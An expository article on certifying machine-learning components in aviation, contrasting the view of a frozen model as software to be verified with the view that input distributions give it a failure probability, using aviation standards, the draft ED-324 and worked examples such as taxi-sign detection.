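# Machine-Learning Components as Stochastic Processes in Safety Assurance

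## Failures, safety targets and learned components

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence an outsider can check, that a machine is unlikely enough to hurt people. Engineers have long-established ways of doing this for pumps, wiring and conventional software, but no settled way for components that learn their behaviour from training data. Aircraft, cars and other safety-critical systems now contain such components.

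Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, studied an unmanned aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network uses images of the ground ahead, taken by a camera on the wing, to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 2 metres of the centreline, but the network's estimates are sometimes wrong, so someone must decide whether the aircraft is safe enough to move without a pilot. That person must first choose whether to ask if the network is correct, as one would for a computer program, or how often it fails, as one would for a pump.

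### Random and systematic failures

Engineers call a failure random when they describe its time of occurrence by a probability. For example, nobody can say on which flight a pump bearing will wear out and seize, but records from thousands of bearings support a failure rate. A systematic failure comes from a design error and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. If a programmer wrote "less than" where the requirement called for "at most", the program gives the wrong answer at the boundary value on every aircraft in the fleet, however long it has been in service. Replacing a worn bearing fixes the problem, but reinstalling the program does not, because the new copy contains the same mistake.

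The distinction matters for redundancy. If two pumps each fail on one flight in 10,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail on about one flight in 100 million. Two computers running the same faulty program offer no such protection, because an input that makes one give a wrong output will do the same to the other. A commenter on European certification rules made this point in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017), noting that a development error in identical redundant systems can produce a catastrophic condition even though nothing has failed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also separates errors from failures. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on how manufacturers can show that aircraft systems are safe, defines a failure as an occurrence that stops a part from functioning as intended. An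 error is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, which may cause failures but does not count as one.

Civil aviation therefore sets a failure-probability budget for hardware, but for software it requires a degree of development rigour and assigns no failure probability. The FAA reasons that engineers can find the design errors in a simple device by testing every state. For a complex device, they cannot list all the states, or could never run all the tests, so they control the development process instead by writing down requirements, checking them, tracing them into the design, and verifying each step. The industry calls this development assurance. Rapita Systems, a company that sells software verification tools, says the practical reason for the split is that no agreed method exists for calculating the rate of failures due to design errors.

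### The scale of harm

The severity of a possible failure determines both how probable it may be and how demanding the development process must be. The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes and assigns each an allowable average probability per flight hour. This average is the number of occurrences predicted over the life of all aircraft of a type, divided by the hours they will fly. The allowable maximum is the safety target, called the "quantitative safety objective" in aviation documents. The encyclopaedia article *AC 25.1309-1*, named after the FAA circular, pairs the same classes with development assurance levels, from A for the most demanding process to E for the least.

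| Severity | Typical effect | Safety target, per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
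| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | none | E |

British regulators worked out the figure of one in a billion for Concorde in the 1960s, and EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, a set of rules and guidance for large aeroplanes, repeats the arithmetic. Serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. A new design should do no worse, so all its systems together may cause at most one serious accident per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Because nobody could add up the risk from every system on an aircraft to check that total, the regulators assumed, "arbitrarily" in EASA's word, that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or 10⁻⁹ per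 hour.

Besides setting a probability target, regulators require that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable. The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Even a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ does not satisfy the FAA if experience indicates that the event can happen.

An assurance level expresses how hard people looked for mistakes. Nobody has a way to convert that into a failure rate, so the table's last two columns are not equivalent, and level A does not mean that software fails less than once in a billion hours. When EASA proposed to write the link between severity and assurance level into its guidance as a safety objective, Airbus replied that assigning a level is not a safety objective, and Boeing warned that readers might infer a relationship between a level and a probability of failure. EASA agreed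 with Boeing's comment and withdrew the contested text, but it still held that for development errors the target "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the process, such as level A.

### How a fault tree divides a target

A safety target applies to an event at the level of the aircraft, and engineers usually use a fault tree to turn it into requirements for particular parts. The tree has the unwanted event at the top and its possible causes below, joined by gates. Under an OR gate, any one cause is enough, and the probabilities add if they are small. Under an AND gate, all the causes must occur together, and their probabilities multiply if the causes are independent. Engineers can work up the tree to check that the parts are good enough, or down from the target to give each part its share of the allowed probability.

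Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, adapts a small example from an earlier case study. A camera and a neural network look for No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis, and the system alerts the crew when the aircraft nears a prohibited area. The pilots are also looking out for the signs, so a lost or faulty alert ranks as minor, with a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The earlier study's tree allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the network misses. It then halves that figure, assuming that a flight lasts four hours and passes two signs on average. This leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the learned part, or one missed sign in 5,000 taxi operations.

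Recommended practice is to leave errors in conventional software out of a fault tree, and this tree omits logic errors in the braking controller and the flight warning system. But it includes a box for the network, with a number in it. Pai acknowledges that this departs from convention and defends it. Much of the disagreement over learned components is about whether that box belongs in the tree.

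### Trained models, frozen and adaptive

A trained model is a function, *f*: *X* → *Y*, from a space of inputs to a space of outputs, with parameters that an algorithm has fitted to data. In the runway case, an input is an image of 360 by 200 pixels in three colour channels, or 216,000 numbers. The outputs are the estimated distance from the centreline and the estimated heading error. The model computes them through roughly a hundred layers of arithmetic with more than two million adjustable parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts these parameters until the estimates for a collection of images come close to the known values. The developers hope that the model generalises, that is, gives acceptable answers for images outside the collection.

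Developers can then freeze the model, so that its parameters no longer change in service. Pai stresses that a frozen model is deterministic, meaning that an identical input always produces an identical output. Its mistakes are therefore systematic in the strict sense. If it misjudges the aircraft's position from a particular image, it will do so every time it receives that image, and nothing in it wears out. An adaptive model keeps learning in operation, so the function in flight may differ from the one engineers tested. Asaadi and colleagues note that such changes can invalidate a safety argument that the authorities have already accepted. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three engineers at aerospace companies, report that the FAA draws the same distinction between "learned" and "learning" AI and intends its initial approvals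 for models that stay fixed once deployed.

A model usually works with other software. Some of it crops and scales the camera image before it reaches the network, and more may combine several outputs before anything acts on them. Engineers assure the model and this software as one unit, called a learned component or, in aviation documents, a "machine learning constituent". They also state the conditions in which the component is meant to work, called its operational design domain. For a taxiing aircraft, these might be certain runways, speeds, weather and hours of the day. For Pai, a careful account of the domain includes how often the different inputs occur, since a model that errs only in heavy rain will err more often in Bergen than in Cairo.

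Keeping a system inside its domain can itself be a problem. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a car that is allowed to drive itself only on freeways, by day and in good weather. If the car uses computer vision to check for fog, that check will sometimes be wrong.

### Why the usual software evidence does not carry over

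Two standard kinds of evidence no longer work when engineers treat a frozen model like any other software, which is a natural choice because the model is deterministic and its errors are systematic.

One problem is traceability. DO-178C, the prevailing standard for airborne software, presumes that requirements can be traced to code and back. A reviewer can ask which requirement a line of code serves, and a line that can't be traced to one is suspect. Reviewers can't do this with a network's weights, the parameters that scale each signal. No requirement specifies that weight number 1,400,312 should be 0.037, and Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that people cannot interpret these numbers well enough to link them directly to requirements. The intended behaviour comes from the training data instead of written "shall" statements.

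The other is structural coverage, a measure of how much of a program's code the tests have run. It is informative for conventional software because the code branches. A block that handles a sensor fault runs only when a test simulates the fault, so a gap in coverage shows either a missing test or code that serves no purpose. A neural network performs much the same arithmetic on every image, using every neuron. One test case can therefore yield 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, which means that full coverage does not show that the testing was thorough.

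According to the National Academies, data specify the correct behaviour of a learned component, but this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example for every possible input. A trained component may also meet the specification for the wrong reasons. The academies cite a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. A test set with the same snowy bears would not have exposed this flaw.

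Neogi (2024), in *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, a NASA presentation to the FAA, argues that the evidence engineers use for hardware does not transfer easily to learned components. Physical quantities mostly vary smoothly, so a few measurements support broad conclusions. For example, a beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine. Limited testing of a learned component, however, gives no compelling evidence about its behaviour under all conditions. A careful development process does not guarantee a good model either, though Neogi thinks it is likely to help.

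EASA's response is learning assurance, which extends development assurance to the data and the training. It requires planned actions that give adequate confidence that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected, so that the component meets its requirements "at a specified level of performance", with sufficient generalisation and robustness. The definition is modelled on that of development assurance, but adds a measured level of performance.

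Engineers increasingly present their evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is fit for its purpose. The top claim might be that an aircraft will not leave the runway while taxiing. Narrower claims support the top claim, and evidence such as test results or design reviews supports each narrower claim. According to Neogi, safety is not a property of a learned component by itself, because the same component may be safe in one system and dangerous in another. The argument therefore has to cover the component, the assumptions about its surroundings, and their combined effect.

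### Chance, ignorance and time

Probability can describe the failures of a frozen model, even though the model itself is deterministic, because nobody knows in advance which image the camera will deliver next. Let *M*₁ equal 1 if the network's estimate for the first image is unacceptably wrong, and 0 if it is acceptable. *M*₁ is a random variable, a quantity whose value depends on the outcome of something uncertain. Here the only uncertainty is which image arrives, since the image determines the value of *M*₁. The sequence *M*₁, *M*₂, *M*₃ and so on, with one variable for each image as the aircraft rolls, is a stochastic process, which is a family of random variables indexed by time.

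An invented example shows why the sequence matters. Suppose one image in ten produces a bad estimate. If the errors were independent, the probability of three bad estimates in a row would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. But neighbouring images look alike, and glare that spoils one will probably spoil the next. If a bad estimate follows a bad estimate with probability 0.7, the probability of three in a row is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.049. The error rate per image is the same in both cases, but three bad estimates in a row, which could steer an aircraft off course, are 49 times as likely in the second.

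Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty about which input comes next, and more study does not remove it. A meteorologist may know exactly how often fog covers an airfield and still not know whether tomorrow will be foggy. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and evidence can reduce it. For example, a frozen model either misreads a wet runway at dusk or does not, but its makers may not have discovered which.

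Engineers express both failure rates and their confidence in those rates as probabilities, which can cause confusion. In the statement "we are 95% confident that the component fails on fewer than one input in 10,000", the one in 10,000 is a limit on the component's long-run failure frequency, and the 95% describes how strongly the available evidence supports that limit. More tests could raise the 95% without any change in the component.

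### Four positions

Engineers have drawn four different conclusions from this. Some hold that a trained model is software, so engineers should ask whether it is correct and look for evidence that people built and verified it rigorously. Others, including Pai, accept that a frozen model is deterministic but argue that it still has a failure probability, determined by how often the inputs it gets wrong occur in use. Asaadi and colleagues model the entire system, including its controller, surroundings and movement over time, as a stochastic process and calculate how confident one can be that it stays within its limits. Some engineers would not rely on the learned component for safety. They would use independent monitors, backups and other parts of the design to keep the system safe when the component is wrong.

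## The view that a trained model is software to be found correct or incorrect

Engineers who treat trained models as software start from the fact that a frozen model always gives the same output for the same input. If the taxiing aircraft's network puts the centreline a metre too far left whenever the sun is low, nothing on the aircraft has broken. Somebody collected too few images of low sun, labelled them badly, or chose a network that cannot distinguish glare from paint. These are design mistakes, and engineers fix them as they would a software bug, by finding the cause, correcting it and checking the correction.

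A failure probability could allow a known, repairable fault to remain in use. Suppose testers discover that the network always misjudges one taxiway junction after rain, and that this scene accounts for one use in 50,000. If the safety target allows one failure in 10,000, the component can still pass. The average also doesn't show who bears the risk. The fault endangers only crews who use that airport, and crews based there meet it every wet day. An engineer who has to show that the component is correct cannot offset the danger to those crews with the safety of others.

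### Why airborne software has no failure rate

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, acknowledges many methods for predicting software reliability but does not treat their results as trustworthy enough to base an approval on.

Software failure rates are hard to estimate. Engineers calculate a pump's failure rate by observing many pumps, each of which wears differently. A thousand copies of a program all have the same design, so they provide no such sample. How often a faulty program fails also depends on how people use it. A program that confuses "less than" with "at most" fails daily on an aircraft that reaches the boundary value daily, and never on one that stays below it. After verifiers correct every error they found, the remaining errors are the ones their methods missed, so the number found is a poor guide to how many remain or how much harm they could do.

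The committee rejected the methods available to it but did not show that a software failure probability is meaningless. Developers of learned components routinely measure performance on thousands of sampled inputs. Engineers derive tests of conventional software from its requirements, and these tests provide no comparable measurement.

### A draft standard for learned components

The main expression of the software view is a draft standard, ED-324/ARP6983, from a joint committee of EUROCAE, which develops standards for aviation equipment in Europe, and SAE International, an American engineering standards body. The committee began work in 2019 by asking where the existing standards fell short. AVSI (2020), an aerospace research cooperative, raised similar questions about how to determine that training data are correct and complete, and how much retraining a change of sensor would require.

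The committee published its findings as a statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which compares the standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems with the way people develop machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee was concerned that weights are difficult to trace to requirements, and that gaps in the training data can cause unintended behaviour that conventional verification is poor at predicting or detecting. It also worried about the rest of the aircraft, because engineers describe a learned component's performance with probabilities, and the conventional systems that receive its output have to allow for that uncertainty.

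The committee, like EASA, answers with learning assurance, which extends development assurance to the data and the training. In EASA's version, engineers document where each dataset came from, check its labels and its coverage of the operational design domain, and keep records that trace how they produced each version of the model. Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*, compared the committee's learning assurance objectives with existing guidance from aviation, the car industry and elsewhere. Only three of the documents they reviewed covered more than half of the objectives.

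Engineers assure the learned component as a unit. Under the draft, this component may contain several pieces of software and hardware, or form part of a single piece. The existing standards still cover everything outside its boundary.

Committee members described the draft's narrow scope to the FAA in a slide presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The first issue covers only frozen models trained by supervised learning, that is, from examples paired with the right answers. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, is left to a second issue. The first issue also stops at level C, so a manufacturer whose hazard assessment calls for level A or B cannot use it. The committee presents this limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that its members have not agreed on any guidance for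 the two higher levels. Conventional software has long been used at level A, where an error could be catastrophic, for example in flight controls. The committee most closely associated with treating a trained model as software does not yet do so at that level.

Publication of ED-324 has slipped repeatedly. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) gave the second quarter of 2025 as the expected date of a first public version. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's public consultation that summer also drew extensive comments. The committee then aimed for June 2026, while EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave a target of the third quarter. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026 and gives 7 December as the date of the next meeting.

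### The W-shaped life cycle

Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements through design to code, and the right arm runs up through tests, each of which checks the matching stage on the left. A 2020 project on neural networks in avionics led EASA to a W-shaped process, and the committee uses a similar one. The first V in the W produces a trained model, which the second puts on the aircraft's hardware.

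In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) take a model through this process. Helicopters have no sensor for their weight, so operators add up cautious figures for the empty aircraft, people, fuel and cargo. A better estimate would improve terrain warnings and show how much life is left in mechanical parts. The engineers, from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, assume the safety assessment has assigned the estimator level C.

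At the top of the first V, engineers write the component's requirements and describe its operational design domain. Here the domain is a permitted range for each of 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, which the system samples twice a second for 25 steps. If the inputs fall outside the domain, the component must mark its output as invalid. Engineers then gather records from the helicopters in service, prepare them, and divide them into training and test sets. Next, they choose a type of network and train it. On the upward side of the V, they check the trained model against its requirements, using test data not used in training. They also review whether the requirements are correct and complete.

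A document called the model description links the two Vs. It records every operation in the network, how data pass between operations, and the value of every parameter, but omits anything that matters only for training. It also states how closely the version on the aircraft must match the trained one.

In the second V, engineers turn this description into software under DO-178C, or into electronics under DO-254, the equivalent standard for hardware. Valot and colleagues stored the parameters separately from the code so that they could retrain the model without rewriting the program. They also had to replace some of the network's functions, because some required slow calculations and others could produce values of any size, which might overflow the computer's number format. The replacements clip each value to between 0 and 1. Such a change affects accuracy and can require engineers to return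 to training, so the process is less direct than the W suggests.

The last arm consists of tests on the processors that would be used in flight. Engineers check that the code scales its inputs correctly, that each estimate takes less than a millisecond, and that the deployed model reproduces the trained one. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that this last point can be checked only on the assembled whole. Most of the draft governs how people work, but the FAA would prefer more emphasis on evaluating the finished component.

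### Whether the same input gives the same output

On its page, EUROCAE writes that AI systems, unlike other avionics software, have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". That seems to contradict the premise of the committee's own standard. The phrase probably predates the draft, because it appears in the group's founding objectives, which still list the statement of concerns as due within six months. The Air Current, an aviation news publication, is more careful in its glossary, where it writes that a frozen model may be deterministic on suitable hardware.

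Hardware can affect a model's output because computers round numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, calculating 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 from left to right gives 1. Adding the last two terms first gives −99,999,999, which the computer rounds to −100,000,000, so the total becomes 0. A layer of a neural network may add up thousands of products. A graphics processor divides this work among many units, and some programs combine the partial sums in whatever order they arrive, so two runs on the same chip can differ in the last digits. On a shared server, the number of requests processed together can also affect the order. Programmers can prevent these differences by fixing the order of every sum, but this usually makes the program slower.

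Such tiny differences are harmless unless a decision depends on them. If a system raises an alert when its output reaches 0.5, it will raise one at 0.5000001 but not at 0.4999999.

Moving a model to another machine causes a different kind of discrepancy. Each machine may be perfectly consistent, and yet the two may disagree, because they use different number formats or because their compilers arrange the arithmetic differently. The model on the aircraft is then not random, but it is a slightly different function from the one the engineers tested. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, worked out how much of this a component can tolerate. For an input *x*, let *y* be the true value, *t*(*x*) the trained model's estimate and *d*(*x*) the deployed model's estimate. Then

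|*d*(*x*) − *y*| ≤ |*t*(*x*) − *y*| + |*d*(*x*) − *t*(*x*)|.

If the two models' outputs never differ by more than ε, the deployed model's average error exceeds the trained model's by at most ε. An earlier version of the weight estimator had an average error of 0.053 against a limit of 0.07, so ε could be at most 0.017. Another accuracy measure lowered that maximum to 0.008. On an avionics processor using 32-bit numbers, the largest difference across the test data was 0.0000007. A coarser 16-bit format failed because it produced differences of up to 0.02.

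The 2026 study set a stricter condition, requiring the deployed model's output to match the trained model's bit for bit. The engineers tried nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format, and eight met the condition. The ninth used an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step, so it rounded once where the trained model rounded twice. Turning that instruction off with a strict compiler setting restored the match. The engineers checked for matches on their test inputs, which is strong evidence but does not cover every possible input.

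Memory can also make a deterministic model look erratic. The weight estimator is a recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next, so values left over from one take-off could affect the estimate for another. The engineers reset this memory to zero before each estimate. A damaged hardware memory cell could also corrupt a parameter, so the software compares the stored parameters with a checksum at power-on. The committee keeps such faults in the random category, with other failures of the hardware that runs the model.

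Some of the variation in generative models' output is deliberate. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the program around it usually picks one at random. Developers can avoid this randomness by always taking the likeliest candidate, or reproduce the same picks by reusing the same random numbers. Even then, a rounding difference can reverse the order of two nearly equal candidates, and the rest of the text may differ as a result. Developers also commonly train these models with reinforcement learning, and the draft's first issue does not cover models trained that way.

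The premise of the software view holds for a small supervised model on an ordinary avionics processor, because engineers can make the model's output repeatable and test whether it is.

### What counts as correct

A model with repeatable output still needs a definition of correctness. According to the August 2025 slides, a deployed model is software and is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". A note in brackets allows a correct model to have open problem reports, which are records of known defects that the manufacturer has not fixed by the time of approval. The manufacturer must explain why each defect is tolerable. Conventional software can therefore also enter service with known faults, which partly weakens the concern that a probability might be used to excuse a fault. However, an open problem report does at least require someone to identify the fault and justify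 it individually.

Two bullet points later, the same slides state that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The helicopter example shows why the committee needed both statements. No simple formula connects the flight parameters to the weight, so Valot and colleagues could not specify the right output for each input. They required an average error below 3% of the maximum take-off weight, and estimates that account for more than 80% of the variation in true weight. The model achieved 1.9% and 84.9%, so it is correct by this standard. Almost every estimate is still wrong by some amount, but nobody has to find and remove those errors because the thresholds allow for them, much as a failure probability would.

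The requirements also include a probability. A good average on the test data might be luck, so the engineers required at least a 99% probability that the average over the whole domain lay within 5% of the measured value. To check this, they resampled their test errors 10,000 times, with replacement, and recalculated the average each time to see how much it varied. This gave an upper limit of 2%, below the 3.15% they allowed. A second method, which assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution, required more than 1,811 test samples, and they had 2,110.

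Defenders of the software view can reply that aviation has always accepted instruments that are accurate only within a tolerance. An altimeter with a tolerance of ten metres is not faulty when it reads six metres high, and its software is correct if it performs the specified calculation. The two Vs allow the same separation of accuracy from correctness for a trained model. Engineers need statistics in the first V to determine how accurate the model's calculation is. "Correct or incorrect" applies literally in the second V, since the deployed model either reproduces the trained one or does not. The reply works, but those who make it concede that finding the implementation correct does not show how often the estimates will be badly wrong.

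Engineers can answer some questions about the trained model itself with a yes or no. Valot and colleagues proved that no intermediate value can overflow, using interval bound propagation, which takes the full range of permitted inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that could result. Kirov, in *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, a 2026 conference talk, predicts a large role for formal methods, which establish properties by mathematical proof. But engineers can prove only a property that they can state exactly, and nobody can write down what makes an image a picture of a runway. Even in the helicopter study, proof did not cover every requirement that applied to all inputs. For example, the smallest representable change in the inputs must never shift the output by 0.001 or more, and the evidence for this was a set of measurements with a 99% confidence limit.

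An average error is calculated over a particular set of flights. If operators moved the helicopters from coastal transfers to mountain rescue, the estimator's average error might rise from 1.9% to 4% even though its parameters hadn't changed. A component found correct before the move would then be incorrect after it. For this reason, engineers who hold that the inputs supply the randomness give a fixed model a failure probability.

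## The view that a fixed model has a failure probability set by its inputs

Some engineers give a frozen model a failure probability even though they accept that it is deterministic and that its errors come from its design. Suppose a model gives wrong answers for a fixed set of inputs, and one use in 10,000 produces an input from that set. The model then fails on one use in 10,000, even though nothing in it wears out or varies.

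### Random inputs to a fixed program

This reasoning comes from software reliability theory, which statisticians and computer scientists have been developing since the 1970s. Bev Littlewood, one of the field's leading figures, argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000) that the word "systematic" describes only how a fault turns into a failure, which happens whenever the same input recurs. People who depend on a program want to know how often it will fail in use, and that is uncertain because nobody knows when the next input that triggers a failure will arrive.

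In *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024) compare a running program to a thrown die. A robot hand throws the die in a closed room. The die's height, speed and spin at release, together with the air currents, determine which face lands uppermost. Onlookers who film the release through a window could use a computer to work out the result, so betting on it would not be gambling. If someone covers the window and lets the speed and spin vary widely, each face comes up about one time in six, although the physics is just as deterministic as before.

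Ladkin and his colleagues hold that a program's failure probability belongs to the program together with its inputs, just as the one-in-six chance of rolling a given number belongs to the die together with the range of throws. They say this chance is not a physical property of the die, and they liken that idea to explaining a road accident by a propensity of the cars involved.

Ladkin (2017) had already described the idea more formally in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*. In his example, someone fills an urn with balls while a program is in service. Each time the program runs, this person writes the input on a ball, which is white if the output matched the program's specification and black if it did not. Two balls with the same input always have the same colour, because the program is deterministic. If, after a long period of service, someone draws balls at random, returning each one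 and stirring the urn, the share of black balls drawn will approach the share of runs that failed.

Such draws form a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with two possible outcomes and the same probability of failure each time. Ladkin argues that this model applies to a deterministic program if the program starts every run from the same initial state and the person filling the urn recognises every failure.

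These arguments partly answer the distrust of software reliability models expressed in DO-178C, the airborne software standard. That distrust concerns methods that predict reliability from "developmental metrics", such as code structure or the rate at which developers find defects. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, deal instead with a finished program's record of successes and failures. They wrote the paper to replace an annex on this subject in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, because they found the annex sparse and sometimes misleading. A reliability theorist can also agree that a development assurance level implies no failure rate, since the theory derives the rate from observed behaviour.

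### When the trials are not alike

Many practising engineers remain unconvinced by this view. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022), who work for software companies, describe mechanical engineers who want a reliability figure for software and are not satisfied to hear that it is either 1 or 0. Daniels and Tudor accept that a run either succeeds or fails, but they deny that the probability of success is usually the same on every run.

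One of their examples is a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs. After the counter reaches 65,535, the next run returns it to zero and the program gives a wrong output. Anyone who had watched 65,535 successful runs would be highly confident in the program just before it failed. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and it will fail the next day.

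Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that these examples do not meet the conditions for a Bernoulli process. The counter carries information from one run to the next, so the runs do not start from the same state. The four years of observation include no leap day, so they do not represent the dates when people will use the program.

Ladkin's reply defends the theory, but it also means that engineers have to show that a particular program meets the theory's conditions before they apply it. Trained models often meet the condition about the initial state more easily than conventional software does. A feed-forward network, in which signals pass from input to output without loops, retains nothing between images. A recurrent network, such as the helicopter weight estimator, meets the condition only if its memory starts from the same values each time.

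Recognising every failure is harder, at least in service. Engineers can easily count a network's wrong answers on stored test images because people have already labelled them, but nobody labels the images that an aircraft's camera takes in service. If a network misses a No Entry sign but the pilots see it and stop, there may be no record of the error. A long accident-free history could therefore contain many uncounted failures.

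### The same dispute over learned components

The argument extended to learned components while SAE International and EUROCAE were drafting their joint standard. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates* (2023), an August post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center reported that the drafters were discussing whether a trained model has failure modes, meaning distinct ways of failing, and failure rates. Opinion had already split, as it had over conventional software. Pai thought EASA contradicted itself by accepting failure rates for trained models but not for software. He asked the list's members for their views, but the System Safety mailing list's *August 2023 Archives by date* (2023) shows no reply under that subject.

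Two years later, Pai published his own detailed answer, which exactly defines the failure probability of a trained model and uses that definition to derive requirements from a safety target. Parts of this work have informed the drafting of the standard.

### The definition

Let *f*(*x*) be the model's output for an input *x*, and let *g*(*x*) be the correct output. Define *e*(*x*) as 1 if *f*(*x*) differs from *g*(*x*), and 0 if the two agree. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the next input is *x*. Pai defines the model's failure probability as

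failure probability = Σ *e*(*x*) *p*(*x*),

where the sum runs over every possible input. Inputs that the model gets right contribute nothing, so the result is the total probability of all the inputs that it gets wrong. If the inputs vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. Either way, the result is the share of wrong answers that the model would give over an endless run of random inputs.

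A hypothetical model receives only four kinds of image: dry runways by day (70%), wet runways by day (20%), dry runways at dusk (8%), and wet runways at dusk (2%). If the model is wrong only about wet runways at dusk, its failure probability is 0.02. At a rainier airport, where those images make up 6% of the total, the same model's failure probability is 0.06.

Defenders of the software view worry that an average can hide a known fault from the people it endangers. This is a fair criticism of a single total, but engineers can use the definition to calculate a separate figure for each airport and set a limit for each. The definition does not excuse them from correcting a fault they know about.

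The definition requires a clear line between right and wrong answers. This line is simple to draw for a network that reports whether an image contains a sign, but less so for the helicopter weight estimator. To find the estimator's failure probability, engineers would first have to choose a tolerance, such as 5% of the maximum take-off weight, and then find how often the estimates fall outside it. The estimator's average error of 1.9% does not give that frequency.

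### The link with generalisation error

Pai proves that a classifier's failure probability is exactly its generalisation error under zero-one loss. Machine-learning researchers already used the term "generalisation error" for the average penalty a model would receive on new inputs from the distribution of interest, where a loss function assigns the penalty for each answer. Zero-one loss assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one.

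The proof is short. Let *p*(*x*, *y*) be the probability that the next input is *x* and its correct answer is *y*. By definition,

generalisation error = Σ loss(*f*(*x*), *y*) *p*(*x*, *y*),

where the sum runs over all pairs of inputs and answers. Each input has only one correct answer, *g*(*x*), so *p*(*x*, *y*) equals *p*(*x*) when *y* is that answer and is zero otherwise. Only one term per input remains. Its loss is 1 if the model is wrong about *x* and 0 if the model is right, which is *e*(*x*). The sum is therefore Σ *e*(*x*) *p*(*x*), the failure probability.

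Pai states the result for models that choose between two answers, but the proof works for any number of answers. The result allows safety engineers to use the error rates that developers already measure. If a classifier gets 3% of its test images wrong, and those images are a fair sample of the ones it will receive in service, then 3% is an estimate of its failure probability.

The measured figure may be too low by chance. An earlier proposal, *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020), therefore recommends including a probabilistic upper bound on the generalisation error in the safety analysis. It also distinguishes an error, which is a wrong answer, from a failure, which is the loss of the component's ability to do its job and can also be caused by a broken computer. Pai counts every wrong answer as a failure of the model and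 puts hardware failures in a separate box of the fault tree.

### From a safety target to a miss rate

Pai's main example is the system that warns a taxiing crew about No Entry signs. The fault tree allows the learned component to miss at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of the signs, or one in 5,000 taxi operations. If the alert depended on a single image, the network would have to be that reliable. But the camera takes many images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the component needs to recognise the sign in only some of them.

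The component processes 12 images per approach. That number depends on the aircraft's speed, its braking performance and its crew's reaction time. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or about 15.4 metres per second, and the system has to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. If the pilot takes three seconds to react, the aircraft travels 46 metres before braking starts, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20. This leaves about 19 metres, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds, so 12 images correspond to about ten per second.

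For each image, the network either detects the sign or misses it. Simple software then counts the detections and confirms the sign if there are at least six, in any order. The component therefore fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more of the 12 images.

Let *q* be the probability that the network misses the sign in any one image, and assume for now that the images are independent. The probability that the network misses the sign in the first seven images and detects it in the last five is *q*⁷(1 − *q*)⁵. Each of the 792 ways to arrange seven misses among the 12 images has this same probability, so the probability of exactly seven misses is 792 *q*⁷(1 − *q*)⁵.

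For *i* misses, the number of patterns is C(12, *i*) = 12! / (*i*! (12 − *i*)!), where 12! means 12 × 11 × 10 and so on down to 1. Adding up every case in which the component fails gives

P(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) *q*ⁱ (1 − *q*)¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 7 to 12.

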